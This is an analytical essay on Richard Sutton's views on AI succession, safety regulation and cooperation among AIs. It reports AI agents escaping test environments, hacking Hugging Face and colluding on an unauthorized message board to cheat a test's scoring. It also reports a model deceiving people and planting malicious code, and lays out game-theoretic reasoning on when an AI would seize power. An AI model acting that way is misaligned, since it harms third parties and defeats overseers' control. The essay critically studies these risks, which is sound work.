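Sutton has said little about which successors would deserve the role. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has made that his main question. By a "worthy successor" he means an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He interviewed Sutton in August 2024 for his series on the subject, in an episode titled *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*.

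In September 2025 Faggella held a symposium in New York, which Samuel attended for Vox. Faggella described consciousness there as a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity as the torch that currently carries it. If AI could carry the flame further and experience bliss that no human could imagine, he asked, shouldn't people let it? He wants a successor to have both consciousness and what he calls autopoiesis, an ability to keep developing and create new kinds of value. He would therefore reject a machine that felt nothing as a successor, even if it beat humanity at everything.

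Other people who accept succession in principle attach similar conditions. The astronomer Martin Rees thinks people should step aside if their successors are conscious, according to Faggella's interview *Martin Rees*. In Faggella's interview *Joe Carlsmith*, the philosopher proposes that the successor be a wiser civilization that uses AI, which is a kind of society rather than a kind of being.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog (2026) gives the most detailed list of conditions for letting AIs make most high-stakes decisions. There should be strong evidence that the AIs aren't hiding other motives. They should have stable preferences, be good at moral philosophy, be willing to revise their values, and be far more intelligent than people. They should also have already made good decisions where less was at stake, such as in running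 a company. Bentham's Bulldog favors a handover because AIs could be more virtuous and cleverer than humans, and fast enough to make urgent decisions. If there are moral truths for the AIs to find, the blogger guesses that a future without a handover would have less than one percent of the value of the best possible one.

That number is the product of two guesses. The case for succession first requires that someone be able to inspect the AIs, test them and refuse them power if they fail. This takes a good deal of human control for as long as the testing lasts.

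### Kinship and character

When Sutton suggested that people could think of AIs as part of humanity, Patel replied that Nazis were humans too. If people knew that the next generation would be Nazis, he said, they would be alarmed at handing over power, however much kinship they felt. Sutton responded that most people lack a say in who holds power anyway, and that he has a low opinion of the present. Patel gave the example of Russia in the 1900s, where someone who wanted to be rid of the tsar still had good reason to ask what would come next before supporting the Bolsheviks.

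Patel's objection seems right, and Sutton's replies don't really answer it. Being unable to choose between two outcomes is no reason to be indifferent between them. A bad present makes change attractive only if most of the likely changes are improvements, or if there is little left to lose. But there is plenty to lose, since more than four in ten children died before they were five around 1800, and about four in a hundred do today.

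Kinship does not protect the older generation either. Sutton wondered whether humans might be like Neanderthals, making way for a new group of people. Neanderthals were closely enough related to modern humans to have children with them, and people with ancestry from outside Africa still carry around two percent Neanderthal DNA. Yet Neanderthals died out within several thousand years of modern humans spreading across Europe.

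### Successors who feel nothing

Faggella would count it as the worst kind of failure if machines carried on but consciousness died out. Sutton assumes that consciousness can pass to AI. Moravec assumed so too, but the operation he imagined, which transfers a brain to a computer layer by layer, guarantees only that the program behaves like the patient. If consciousness depends on what a system does, the patient wakes up in the computer. If it depends on the biology of brains, the patient has died, even though everyone sees a lively, talkative machine. There is no agreed test that could tell which has happened.

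Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that this ignorance is a reason to wait. People don't yet understand consciousness or value, so replacing humanity could irreversibly destroy things they haven't learned to recognize. A supporter of succession can reply that keeping humans in charge could also do harm, if AIs turn out to be conscious and people treat them badly. But a society that discovers it has wronged its AIs can still change its laws, so waiting is safer even if it proves to be a mistake. A delay of a few centuries would also matter little on the cosmic scale that Sutton and Faggella favour.

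Some critics would object to succession even if the successors were certainly conscious. Samuel argues in Vox that things are valuable to someone, not from a cosmic vantage point, so when a successionist says that AI would be more valuable, she asks, "more valuable to whom?" The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, thinks that keeping humanity human matters as much as preventing its extinction. He says the dead of Pompeii move people today because their jokes, election posters and barstools are so familiar, and he doesn't want anyone to break that connection. He also thinks people have no way to judge inhuman futures morally.

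In 2015 Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for such attitudes. The charge has some force, because people have excused many cruelties by saying "they are not like us". But it is a good argument against mistreating conscious AIs and a much weaker one for letting them take over. People who oppose racism don't conclude that their own group should disappear. Hoel admits that what counts as human is partly subjective, and Samuel concedes that humans have always altered themselves, so neither can simply demand that people stay as they are.

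### Nobody has asked the people who would be replaced

Sutton wants change to be voluntary, which may be the hardest of his wishes to reconcile with the rest of his view. His argument for inevitability assumes many independent actors, a few of whom will build superintelligence whatever the others prefer. Of the world's eight billion people, only the builders would have volunteered. His advice to pursue local goals has a similar problem, since creating the most powerful thing on Earth isn't a local goal.

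Augmentation looks better in this respect, because each person could choose whether to have it. But someone who refused might not be able to get a job or understand the decisions augmented people made. One biologist at Faggella's symposium told Samuel that only a select group of humans would make it through the transformation.

Kulveit bases the objection on legitimacy. Most people want their children to inherit the future, he writes, so successionists can get their way only by force or trickery. Bentham's Bulldog gives several replies. Digital minds might eventually far outnumber humans, so a world run by humans alone would exclude the vast majority of beings from power. Humans could keep control of the resources near Earth and leave distant space to the AIs. Voters in a democracy also already hand over decisions at every election.

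The comparison with elections is the weakest of these replies, since voters can vote their representatives out. Dividing up space is more promising because it would let people keep what they care about most, provided the AIs kept the bargain once humans could no longer enforce it. The argument from numbers is odd because the excluded minds don't exist yet. People worried about disenfranchising trillions of digital minds could hold off on creating them until humans know how to live with them.

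### From inevitable to good

Succession could be inevitable without being good, just as death is inevitable but few people think it good. Sutton recognizes the distinction, and he told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly. Three months earlier, in Singapore, he had been less careful. According to *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), the National University of Singapore's report of his lecture, he said that superintelligent agents were probably several decades away, that AI was the inevitable next step in the development of the universe, and that the outcome would be an "unalloyed good". In the abstract of his 2026 talk in Los Angeles, Sutton again goes straight from inevitability to advising people to embrace AI.

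Inevitability can still be a reason for people to change their attitude. If resistance is hopeless, their effort would be better spent on preparation, and they will probably prepare better if they are calm than if they are terrified. That justifies acceptance, and perhaps courage, which Sutton also recommends. Pride would be justified only if the successors were worth being proud of.

Kulveit thinks people often switch between a modest claim, that some form of succession may happen one day and may even be desirable, and a bold one, that the successions likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good. They defend the modest claim when challenged and return to the bold one afterwards. Sutton's words to Patel and in Singapore are fairly close to this pattern, though he may simply have been speaking loosely to a large audience.

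Kulveit mainly explains why such ideas spread. Most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it is dangerous, and they also want to think of themselves as good. He adds that people are sad at the prospect of becoming obsolete, and that a few prosperous centuries have taught them to assume that progress helps. A story in which the builders help bring about the next stage of the cosmos relieves all of these tensions at once, so he expects it to catch on whether or not it is true. He believes it is false and dangerous, but he offers his explanation as a warning, not a refutation. People who fear AI can also see themselves as heroes, and that is no reason to reject their arguments.

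### Facts and values

A reliable test for consciousness would settle only some of these disputes. If it showed that advanced AIs felt nothing, Faggella and Rees would have to oppose handing the future to them. If it showed that they had rich and happy inner lives, Hoel and Samuel could accept the result and still want humans to continue. Faggella and Rees therefore disagree with many of their opponents at least partly about facts, whereas Hoel and Faggella disagree about whether being human matters in itself.

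Sutton's position is less clear. He says that consciousness can go on without biological humans, but he qualifies the word with "if you will" and usually talks about intelligence and understanding. These remarks don't establish whether he would still welcome a successor that was extremely intelligent but felt nothing.

Sutton's view that the world is pretty bad combines a value judgement with a factual question, whether life is getting better without AI in charge. His hope for voluntary change also combines the two. Surveys could show how many people would agree to succession, and on what terms. If most refused, Sutton would have to decide whether their refusal was a reason to stop or an example of the entitlement he warns against.

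## Are calls for AI safety a cover for centralizing power?

Stopping or even slowing AI succession would require some authority that could tell AI developers what to do, and Sutton distrusts any such authority. At his lecture in Singapore on 6 June 2025, the moderator mentioned people who want to develop AI behind closed doors for safety reasons. Sutton replied, "So many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control."

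He uses "centralized control" to mean a few authorities deciding how people may build AI and what it may do. According to NUS, the university that hosted him, he thinks calls for such control come from fear and divide people who could otherwise live and work together. He also expects central authorities to take too much power, and then become authoritarian or slow everything down with "sclerotic friction". He would rather have many agents cooperate with no one in charge.

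In Edmonton that May, Sutton applied the term to attempts to align AIs with people's goals, as well as to limits on computing power and letters calling for a pause in AI development. BetaKit reports that he compared these with tariffs, economic sanctions and controls on speech, and called the arguments for controlling AI and for controlling people "eerily similar".

Sutton's examples would give an authority very different amounts of power. A limit on computing power needs a government that can count chips and punish people who hide them. The best-known pause letter, published in March 2023, asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months and wanted governments to step in only if the laboratories refused. Aligning an AI with people's goals needs no government, and companies already do some of it when they train chatbots to refuse to help with bombs. Sutton could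 answer that one developer then chooses the aims of a system that millions of people use, and that does concentrate power. But leaving the system unaligned wouldn't give that choice to the users. His worry seems a better argument for having many developers who align their systems differently.

### Openmind and open publication

Sutton tries to practise what he recommends through the Openmind Research Institute, which he co-founded in 2023. Its researchers make all their work freely available so that, as he said in Singapore, "no country can dominate and control this research output". He planned to put the headquarters in Singapore because some other countries make AI institutes sign agreements that keep their work from particular foreigners. Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023) describes the original plan as a network of researchers who would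 live on donations and claim no intellectual property.

The reasoning is that an authority can only control what it can withhold, and it can't withhold a published algorithm. This works for ideas, but powerful AI also takes chips, electricity and money. If Openmind published a much better learning algorithm tomorrow, the companies with the largest data centres could probably do the most with it, unless it ran on hardware as cheap as Sutton hopes. People who wanted to misuse the algorithm could read it too. The Alberta Plan, the research programme Openmind pursues, concedes that every powerful technology has "the potential for abuse", but expresses the conviction that more intelligence will be good for the world overall.

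Academica's *UAlberta professor launches Openmind Research Institute with Huawei funding* reports that the Canadian arm of the Chinese technology company gave Openmind $4.8 million. Neither side will seek intellectual property, and Openmind says Huawei can't influence the research. But a company that faces American restrictions on advanced technology has an obvious interest in research that no government can restrict. Someone could accuse Sutton of what he accuses safety advocates of, holding ideals that serve a powerful organization's interests, but that wouldn't show whether the research is any good.

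### Insincerity, concentration and capture

People who make Sutton's accusation can mean different things. Some mean that safety advocates don't believe their own warnings. Others accept that the advocates are sincere but think their proposals would put too much power in too few hands. Still others think that companies exploit sincere fears to burden smaller rivals with regulation. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit.

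Sutton is mostly worried about the concentration of power. His word "really" hints that calls for AI safety have a hidden purpose, but he also says they come from fear, which makes them sincere. In BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*, from March 2025, he said that "the doomers are out of line and the concerns are overblown". He feared that AI would become a scapegoat for the world's problems, and said that fellow researchers disappointed him by playing into this, which criticizes their judgement without accusing them of lying.

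David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI adviser, accused the company Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Pietsch (2025) in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Jack Clark of Anthropic found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called it convenient for people who want AI to go faster to see AI safety as a mere commercial tactic.

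Yann LeCun, a neural-network pioneer who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in a post of 29 October 2023, which DailyAI reproduced, that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were attempting regulatory capture. He said scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people lobbying for a ban on open AI research. The same month, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were creating fear of human extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source software.

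The economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern "Baptists and bootleggers" in 1983. Both groups favoured laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays, the Baptists because they disapproved of drinking and the bootleggers because they could sell more. LeCun and Ng see Hinton as a Baptist, who sincerely believes in AI regulation, and Altman as a bootlegger, who would profit from it.

### Do the people who warn about AI believe it?

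The best evidence that a warning is sincere is what the person gave up to make it. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger, and he pointed this out when Ng made his accusation. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Hinton added that companies investing in AI have a vested interest in saying it won't go rogue or cause mass unemployment. That seems right, since a company that hopes to sell AI agents to banks doesn't obviously gain by telling them the agents might escape.

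On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies also signed "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). They asked Washington to create international tools for slowing AI development if it began to move beyond human control. The programmer Simon Willison puts the number of signers at 1,324 and names Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among them. Many employees of these companies own shares in them, and a slowdown could make those shares worth less.

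Paul Christiano is harder to classify. He helped invent the method of training language models on human ratings, has worked on safety for the US government, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In his 2026 Hinton Lectures he said that the world should probably slow down now, and put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He was speaking only for himself (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Slowing down now would seem to hurt OpenAI a good deal, which counts against a cynical reading of his board seat.

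Company leaders are a harder case because they warn about the technology while continuing to build it. They usually say that someone will build it anyway, so it should be people who take the danger seriously. This belief is very convenient for them, but they may still hold it sincerely.

In late 2025 Anthropic said that hackers had used its AI to carry out a large cyberattack with almost no human oversight. The Decoder reports that LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of stoking fear with questionable studies in order to shut out open-source competitors. His keynote at the UN's Open Source Week, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), suggests he still held a similar view in 2026. But Egan recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and hacked into other systems. In August Meta disclosed a similar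 incident. These incidents don't confirm the details of Anthropic's earlier study, but they make it hard to dismiss AI-run hacking as a scare story, especially since Meta, one of the main champions of open models, had nothing to gain by inventing one.

### Who wanted the rules?

If safety laws were a plot by large companies, those companies should have wanted them. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, is a good test. It would have required developers to write safety plans for any model that cost more than $100 million to train and to be able to shut it down. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who failed to comply. Legislators had already removed a proposed new regulatory division from the bill.

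OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, as did the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, LeCun, Ng and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell supported it, as did Elon Musk, who owned an AI company. After winning some changes, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it did not cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous. The bill would have given the attorney general more power, and it would have bound only companies that could spend $100 million on a single model. Most of those companies opposed it, whereas the capture theory predicts that they would support it.

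Critics of SB 1047 had a better argument about open models. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't shut down copies on other people's computers, and might have feared being sued for what strangers did with them. A rule can therefore burden open developers even if nobody intended it to.

The following year Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Most of its duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic endorsed it, and when Sacks accused the company of harming startups, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed to the law's exemption for smaller companies. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended the company. Illinois's SB 315 also has a revenue threshold.

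A revenue threshold protects the small rivals that regulatory capture would hurt, and a new company like Sutton's Oak Lab would have little to fear from one. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised its money before it had a product, and a company like that could train a very powerful system long before it earned $500 million a year.

California legislators also considered giving some of the checking to private organizations. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection from injury lawsuits. Certification would have been voluntary. The bill would have benefited certifiers and certified companies, while injured people would have lost some of their power to sue. It looks more like capture than SB 1047 did, because companies with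 many lawyers could most easily get certified. Another California bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let people report their misconduct. It would bind auditors more than developers, and it addresses an obvious way to capture a system of private checks, which is to hire a friendly auditor.

### The companies change their minds

By July 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all calling for some regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that their companies already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while startups and open-source developers would face "a much steeper climb". The capture theory fits better here. Growing evidence of danger could explain why OpenAI and Google came to support regulation, but so could the prospect of rules that few rivals could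 afford to follow, so it is more useful to ask what each company wants the rules to say.

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework would strengthen a government safety institution. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who has spent decades on his own design for general AI, points out that the government's evaluators could not approve or block the release of a model. He calls the proposal "strikingly toothless". In September, OpenAI went further and called for mandatory national regulation (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). Mandatory rules could bind OpenAI too, but requiring companies to submit to tests would achieve much less if no one could act on the results.

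The companies also disagreed about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that companies with closed models stood to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. Amodei has argued that open models are harder to keep safe because their developers can't revoke access or update the safeguards. Supporters see this lack of control as an advantage, because no single company can decide who uses the models. Sutton makes a similar case for publishing Openmind's research.

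Yet within days OpenAI joined Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and dozens of others in a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He did want mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on chips and on distillation (training one model on another's outputs), which he said was helping China.

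Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models, so self-interest alone could easily explain its position. Companies were already lobbying on both sides in 2023. *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (The Star, 2023) described technology leaders asking for regulation while working to make sure the rules favoured them. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, told the US Senate that letting a few large corporations dictate the future of AI was among the most dangerous risks for Americans. He may well be right about the risk, but his firm invests in many of the startups that would compete with those corporations, so he has as much of an interest as Anthropic does.

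### Who would end up with the power?

"Pacing the Frontier" comes closest to what Sutton opposes. Its signers want the US government and its partners to be able to slow the whole field, which would give those governments great power and bind the signers' own employers first. A slowdown could also help the leading companies by keeping their rivals behind them, if it stopped everyone and not only the leaders. Goertzel says that if advanced AI no longer needed large, visible data centres, verifying a pause would take something like a global fascist regime.

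The White House accord of September 2026 is at the other extreme. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The agreement is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump gained some informal influence by saying he would name someone to oversee it, but the companies kept nearly all their power. Sutton's worry about authorities that control too much doesn't fit this case.

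Some safety researchers share his fear of concentrated power but draw nearly the opposite lesson. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. Until now, seizing control has required soldiers, police and officials, who could refuse to take part. AI systems that did their work and obeyed only one leader would remove that obstacle. A company's head could also train hidden loyalties into systems that a government later bought, or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves.

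Davidson and his colleagues want independent experts to inspect AI systems for hidden loyalties, and they want several institutions to have access to the strongest systems so that no one group has a monopoly. They also want developers to train AIs to refuse to help with a coup. Sutton should agree with much of this, because he considers cooperation the source of everything good and they describe how a ruler could stop needing other people's cooperation. But a developer that trained its AI to refuse would be aligning it with human goals, which he counts as centralized control. That category seems too broad to be useful here, because it groups a safeguard against dictators with the things dictators do.

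Other advocates openly accept central authority. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a technology that would let almost anyone destroy civilization, and concludes that only intensive surveillance and effective global governance could then prevent disaster. He acknowledges that such powers could make tyranny worse. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, with no exceptions for their own militaries, and should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

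The charge of using safety as a cover does not fit Bostrom or Yudkowsky, because they say plainly what power they want governments to have and why. Sutton's objection that such authorities will abuse their power still applies fully to their proposals. They would reply that even a bad government leaves people alive who can resist it. That reply depends on how likely AI is to kill everyone, and on whether an authority with that much control over technology could ever be overthrown. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely has good reason to side with Sutton here.

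### What a motive can prove

Suppose Sacks were entirely right that Anthropic's executives issued warnings only to hurt their competitors. Someone who had put the chance of some danger at 10 percent might have raised that estimate on hearing the company's warning. If Anthropic would have given the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning provides no information about the danger. The estimate should then return to 10 percent, not fall to zero, because the other evidence hasn't changed.

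A company can profit from regulation that addresses a real danger, as the history of the ozone layer shows. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the layer, resisted regulation for years, then came out in favour of international limits in 1986. It was developing substitutes and stood to sell them if governments restricted the old products. Critics could fairly have called this self-interest, but researchers with no stake in the chemicals had measured the thinning of the ozone layer over Antarctica.

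Motives matter most when outsiders can't check a claim, as when a company describes a private test of an unreleased model, and much less once others have checked it. Egan reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, which sells no AI, found that Anthropic's most advanced model had, unprompted, used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code. Sutton might say that a government institute benefits from calls for government control. If so, the remedy is for more people to repeat the test, which will require access to the model.

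People could question Sutton's motives in the same way. He now runs a company that safety rules might one day restrict, and he mentioned on the Sequoia Capital podcast that he had talked with his hosts that day about investing. But self-interest would be a poor explanation of his views, because he was already writing about the futility of controlling AI around 2015. Even if self-interest did explain them, central authorities would be no less likely to abuse their power.

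## Could cooperation among many AIs replace control over them?

Sutton's case against central authority leaves open how to stop powerful AIs from harming people. He suggested an answer in his Singapore lecture, where he blamed the dangers of AI on people and said that instead of changing the AI, "we ought to change the world in which they live", as NUS reports. He argued that people who grow up where cooperating isn't rational won't cooperate, and he wants AIs to live in a world where cooperation comes naturally.

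Much safety research tries to change an AI's goals. Sutton would let agents keep different goals and rely on what they gain by working together. Human societies already work partly like this. A baker and a customer can trade without sharing any goals or examining each other's character, because both gain more from the sale than from a theft that ends in court. But this example relies on courts to deter theft, and Sutton has said little about what would take their place among AIs.

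### Upbringing and ignorance

Sutton told IBM in 2025 that people should think of AIs as children, not as tools or slaves. Parents guide and teach their children, who eventually become independent, and children who see compassion and fairness tend to adopt those values. He thinks AIs could learn human values in the same way. He also repeated his old warning that treating AIs as adversaries could make them adversaries.

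This proposal differs slightly from the one in Singapore. An AI that cooperates because it benefits from doing so will stop when the benefit ends, whereas one that has learned to be fair might continue. The fair AI would be much safer, but it's less clear how to make one. Children are born ready to form attachments and soon feel guilt, and they stay weaker than their parents for many years, so parents have time to correct mistakes. An agent that learns by reinforcement starts with whatever reward its designers chose, and it might quickly surpass its teachers. Someone has to choose a reward that lets it learn fairness at all, which means changing the AI as well as its world.

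The big world hypothesis offers another reason to expect cooperation. If the world is too complex for any one mind to know everything, agents that have learned about different parts of it will have useful knowledge to share. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument for markets in 1945, writing that no planner could collect the knowledge scattered among millions of people. In his conversation with Patel, Sutton used the hypothesis to explain why agents must learn on the job, but did not argue that it gives them a reason to cooperate.

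But needing people's knowledge does not reliably lead someone to treat them well. Hernán Cortés depended on interpreters and local allies for much of what he knew about Mexico, and he conquered it with their help.

### When does cooperation pay?

Economists and political scientists often study this question with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single game, each agent scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two selfish agents get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

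Repetition can change this. Suppose the agents expect to play forever, and each threatens to defect permanently after a single betrayal. Let δ, the discount factor, be a number below 1 that sets how much the next round counts compared with this one. The two options are then worth:

Cooperating forever: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

Betraying now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperation is at least as good as betrayal if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, so the discount factor δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, lasting cooperation is worth 30 and betrayal 14. The designers of a reinforcement-learning agent also choose a discount factor (the γ in temporal-difference learning), so they could try to build patient agents.

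This supports Sutton's idea that selfish agents with different goals can cooperate without anyone in charge. But the threat works only if the victim notices the betrayal. At a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that could collect 5 points a round undetected for at least seven rounds would do better by betraying. Constant betrayal is also stable, since an agent that expects betrayal gains nothing by being the only one to cooperate. Agents may therefore never try cooperating, even in an environment where cooperation is possible.

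The argument is much weaker when one agent becomes far stronger than the other. Suppose the stronger agent could seize a one-time prize worth 40, and the victim could not punish it afterwards. At a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation is still worth 30, so a selfish agent would do better to seize the prize. A more patient agent, with a discount factor above 0.925, would decline. But if the prize were land or data centres that brought in 4 points every round, a selfish agent would seize it however patient it was, because cooperation brings in only 3 points a round.

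Making the attempt riskier would help. If the attempt had a 70 percent chance of success, and failure left the agent with nothing, it would be worth 28, slightly less than cooperation. People could lower the odds of success by watching for preparations, keeping backups and limiting what any one AI can reach. These are forms of control, though many people could exercise them.

Sutton's forecast makes this problem worse. He expects power to go to the most intelligent things, but the threat that sustains cooperation works only if the weaker party can still hurt the stronger one. His best reply is that there would be many AIs of similar strength, and the rest could join forces against any that tried to take over. That might well protect the AIs from one another, but it would protect people only if some of the AIs had a reason to defend them.

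### Cooperating against someone else

The threat of retaliation also holds cartels together. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and three fellow economists let simple reinforcement-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level. When one undercut the other, the other punished it with lower prices, and then both gradually raised their prices again. They did this without communicating or being told to collude. The programs cooperated without central control, and the simulated customers paid higher prices as a result.

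The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described better examples for Sutton's case in *Governing the Commons* (1990), her study of communities that manage shared resources themselves. Villagers in Törbel, in the Swiss Alps, have shared their high pastures for centuries under a rule that nobody may send up more cows than they can feed through the winter. A local official fines people who break the rule and keeps half of each fine. The system doesn't need a distant authority to run it, but it does rely on monitoring and punishment. The villagers are also roughly equal in power and have to go on living in the same valley. A society of AIs and people might have none of these advantages unless someone provided them.

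### Rights that give an AI something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider an AI whose goals conflict with those of people. Both sides would be better off leaving each other alone, but each has reason to disable the other first, which puts them in a prisoner's dilemma with very high stakes. The AI has little to lose, because it owns nothing and its owners can switch it off or retrain it at any time.

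Salib and Goldstein think that a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protections many countries give animals, would change little. They propose giving such AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which the law already gives corporations. An AI could then work for pay and spend what it earned on its own goals. People and AIs could make many small trades that each required little trust, and over time these would be worth more to both than a war. In the game above, the aim is to raise the value of cooperation above that of the prize.

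This is more specific than anything Sutton has proposed, but it fits his wish for legal and social arrangements under which people share power with AIs. It probably works best while the two sides are about equally powerful. The Cherokee had treaties with the United States and won a Supreme Court case against Georgia in 1832, but the government forced them off their land a few years later, and thousands died. Their legal rights didn't protect them because a much stronger party wanted the land, and people might one day be weaker than AIs.

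Commerce doesn't reliably prevent war. Britain and Germany were major trading partners in 1914. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in 1995 that a shift in power can cause a war even when both sides know that a peaceful bargain would be better. The side that is getting stronger can't credibly promise to keep the bargain later, so the other side has a reason to fight while it still can. If AIs are rapidly gaining on people, both sides will know it. Giving AIs property rights might even speed up the shift, because they could reinvest what they earned.

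### Markets with rules

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from the possibility that general intelligence could first appear in a network of narrower agents that hire one another. One agent could gather a company's accounts, another analyse them and a third write a report that none could have produced alone. Testing each agent separately would reveal little about what the network could do.

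They propose to place such agents in "sandbox economies", markets that are wholly or partly closed off from the real economy. The designers would set the rules for transactions, keep records that auditors can check and track each agent's reputation, and people would supervise the whole system. An agent that cheated its partners would lose business, so it would have the same reason to be honest as an online seller who depends on good reviews.

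Of these proposals, this one comes closest to changing the environment in which AIs operate. But it is decentralized only in the way that a stock exchange is. Traders make their own decisions, while the exchange admits them, sets the rules and can stop trading. Sutton's worry that authorities abuse their power would apply to whoever ran the market. Several competing markets would limit that danger, though owners might then move their agents to the one with the weakest rules.

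### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents cooperated without anyone's permission. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It had given tens of thousands of them separate tasks and meant to keep them isolated, but some found ways to communicate. Many of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

OpenAI let outsiders investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found in the agents' messages and records in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 joined the attack. Most seem to have been looking for information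 about how OpenAI would score the test, so that they could cheat.

The agents cooperated well with one another. They shared discoveries freely, and some that were running out of time passed on their notes. Some risked their own chance of success by taking part in experiments to help the others. They developed conventions for claiming a job or vetoing a plan, and the investigators did not notice any free-riding. But better teamwork among the agents left Hugging Face, which had no part in the arrangement, worse off.

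Many of the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. A search of about 1,300 records found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none that tried. One agent declined to join the attack because it judged the activity malicious. In another case, an agent asked the group whether it could email a real researcher to request data. A second agent vetoed this as deception, and the first obeyed. So peers could restrain one another, but they rarely did. More than 90 percent of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began soon joined it, and one gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue.

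Sutton could object that this was a poor test of his proposal. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of a single research model, so they were hardly a society of agents with different goals. The test was also badly designed. Its makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible to solve as intended, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. This supports his point that agents respond to their environment, and the attack might not have happened if the tasks had been solvable.

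Yet the agents' behaviour doesn't fit his explanation of cooperation well. He wants to arrange the world so that cooperating is rational, but these agents often helped others when they had nothing to gain, and the investigators found only a few explicit trades. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson reports OpenAI's view that training played an important part, because the company had taught its agents to work under the direction of other agents. If so, their willingness to cooperate came from changes to the AI, and better incentives alone might not have limited it.

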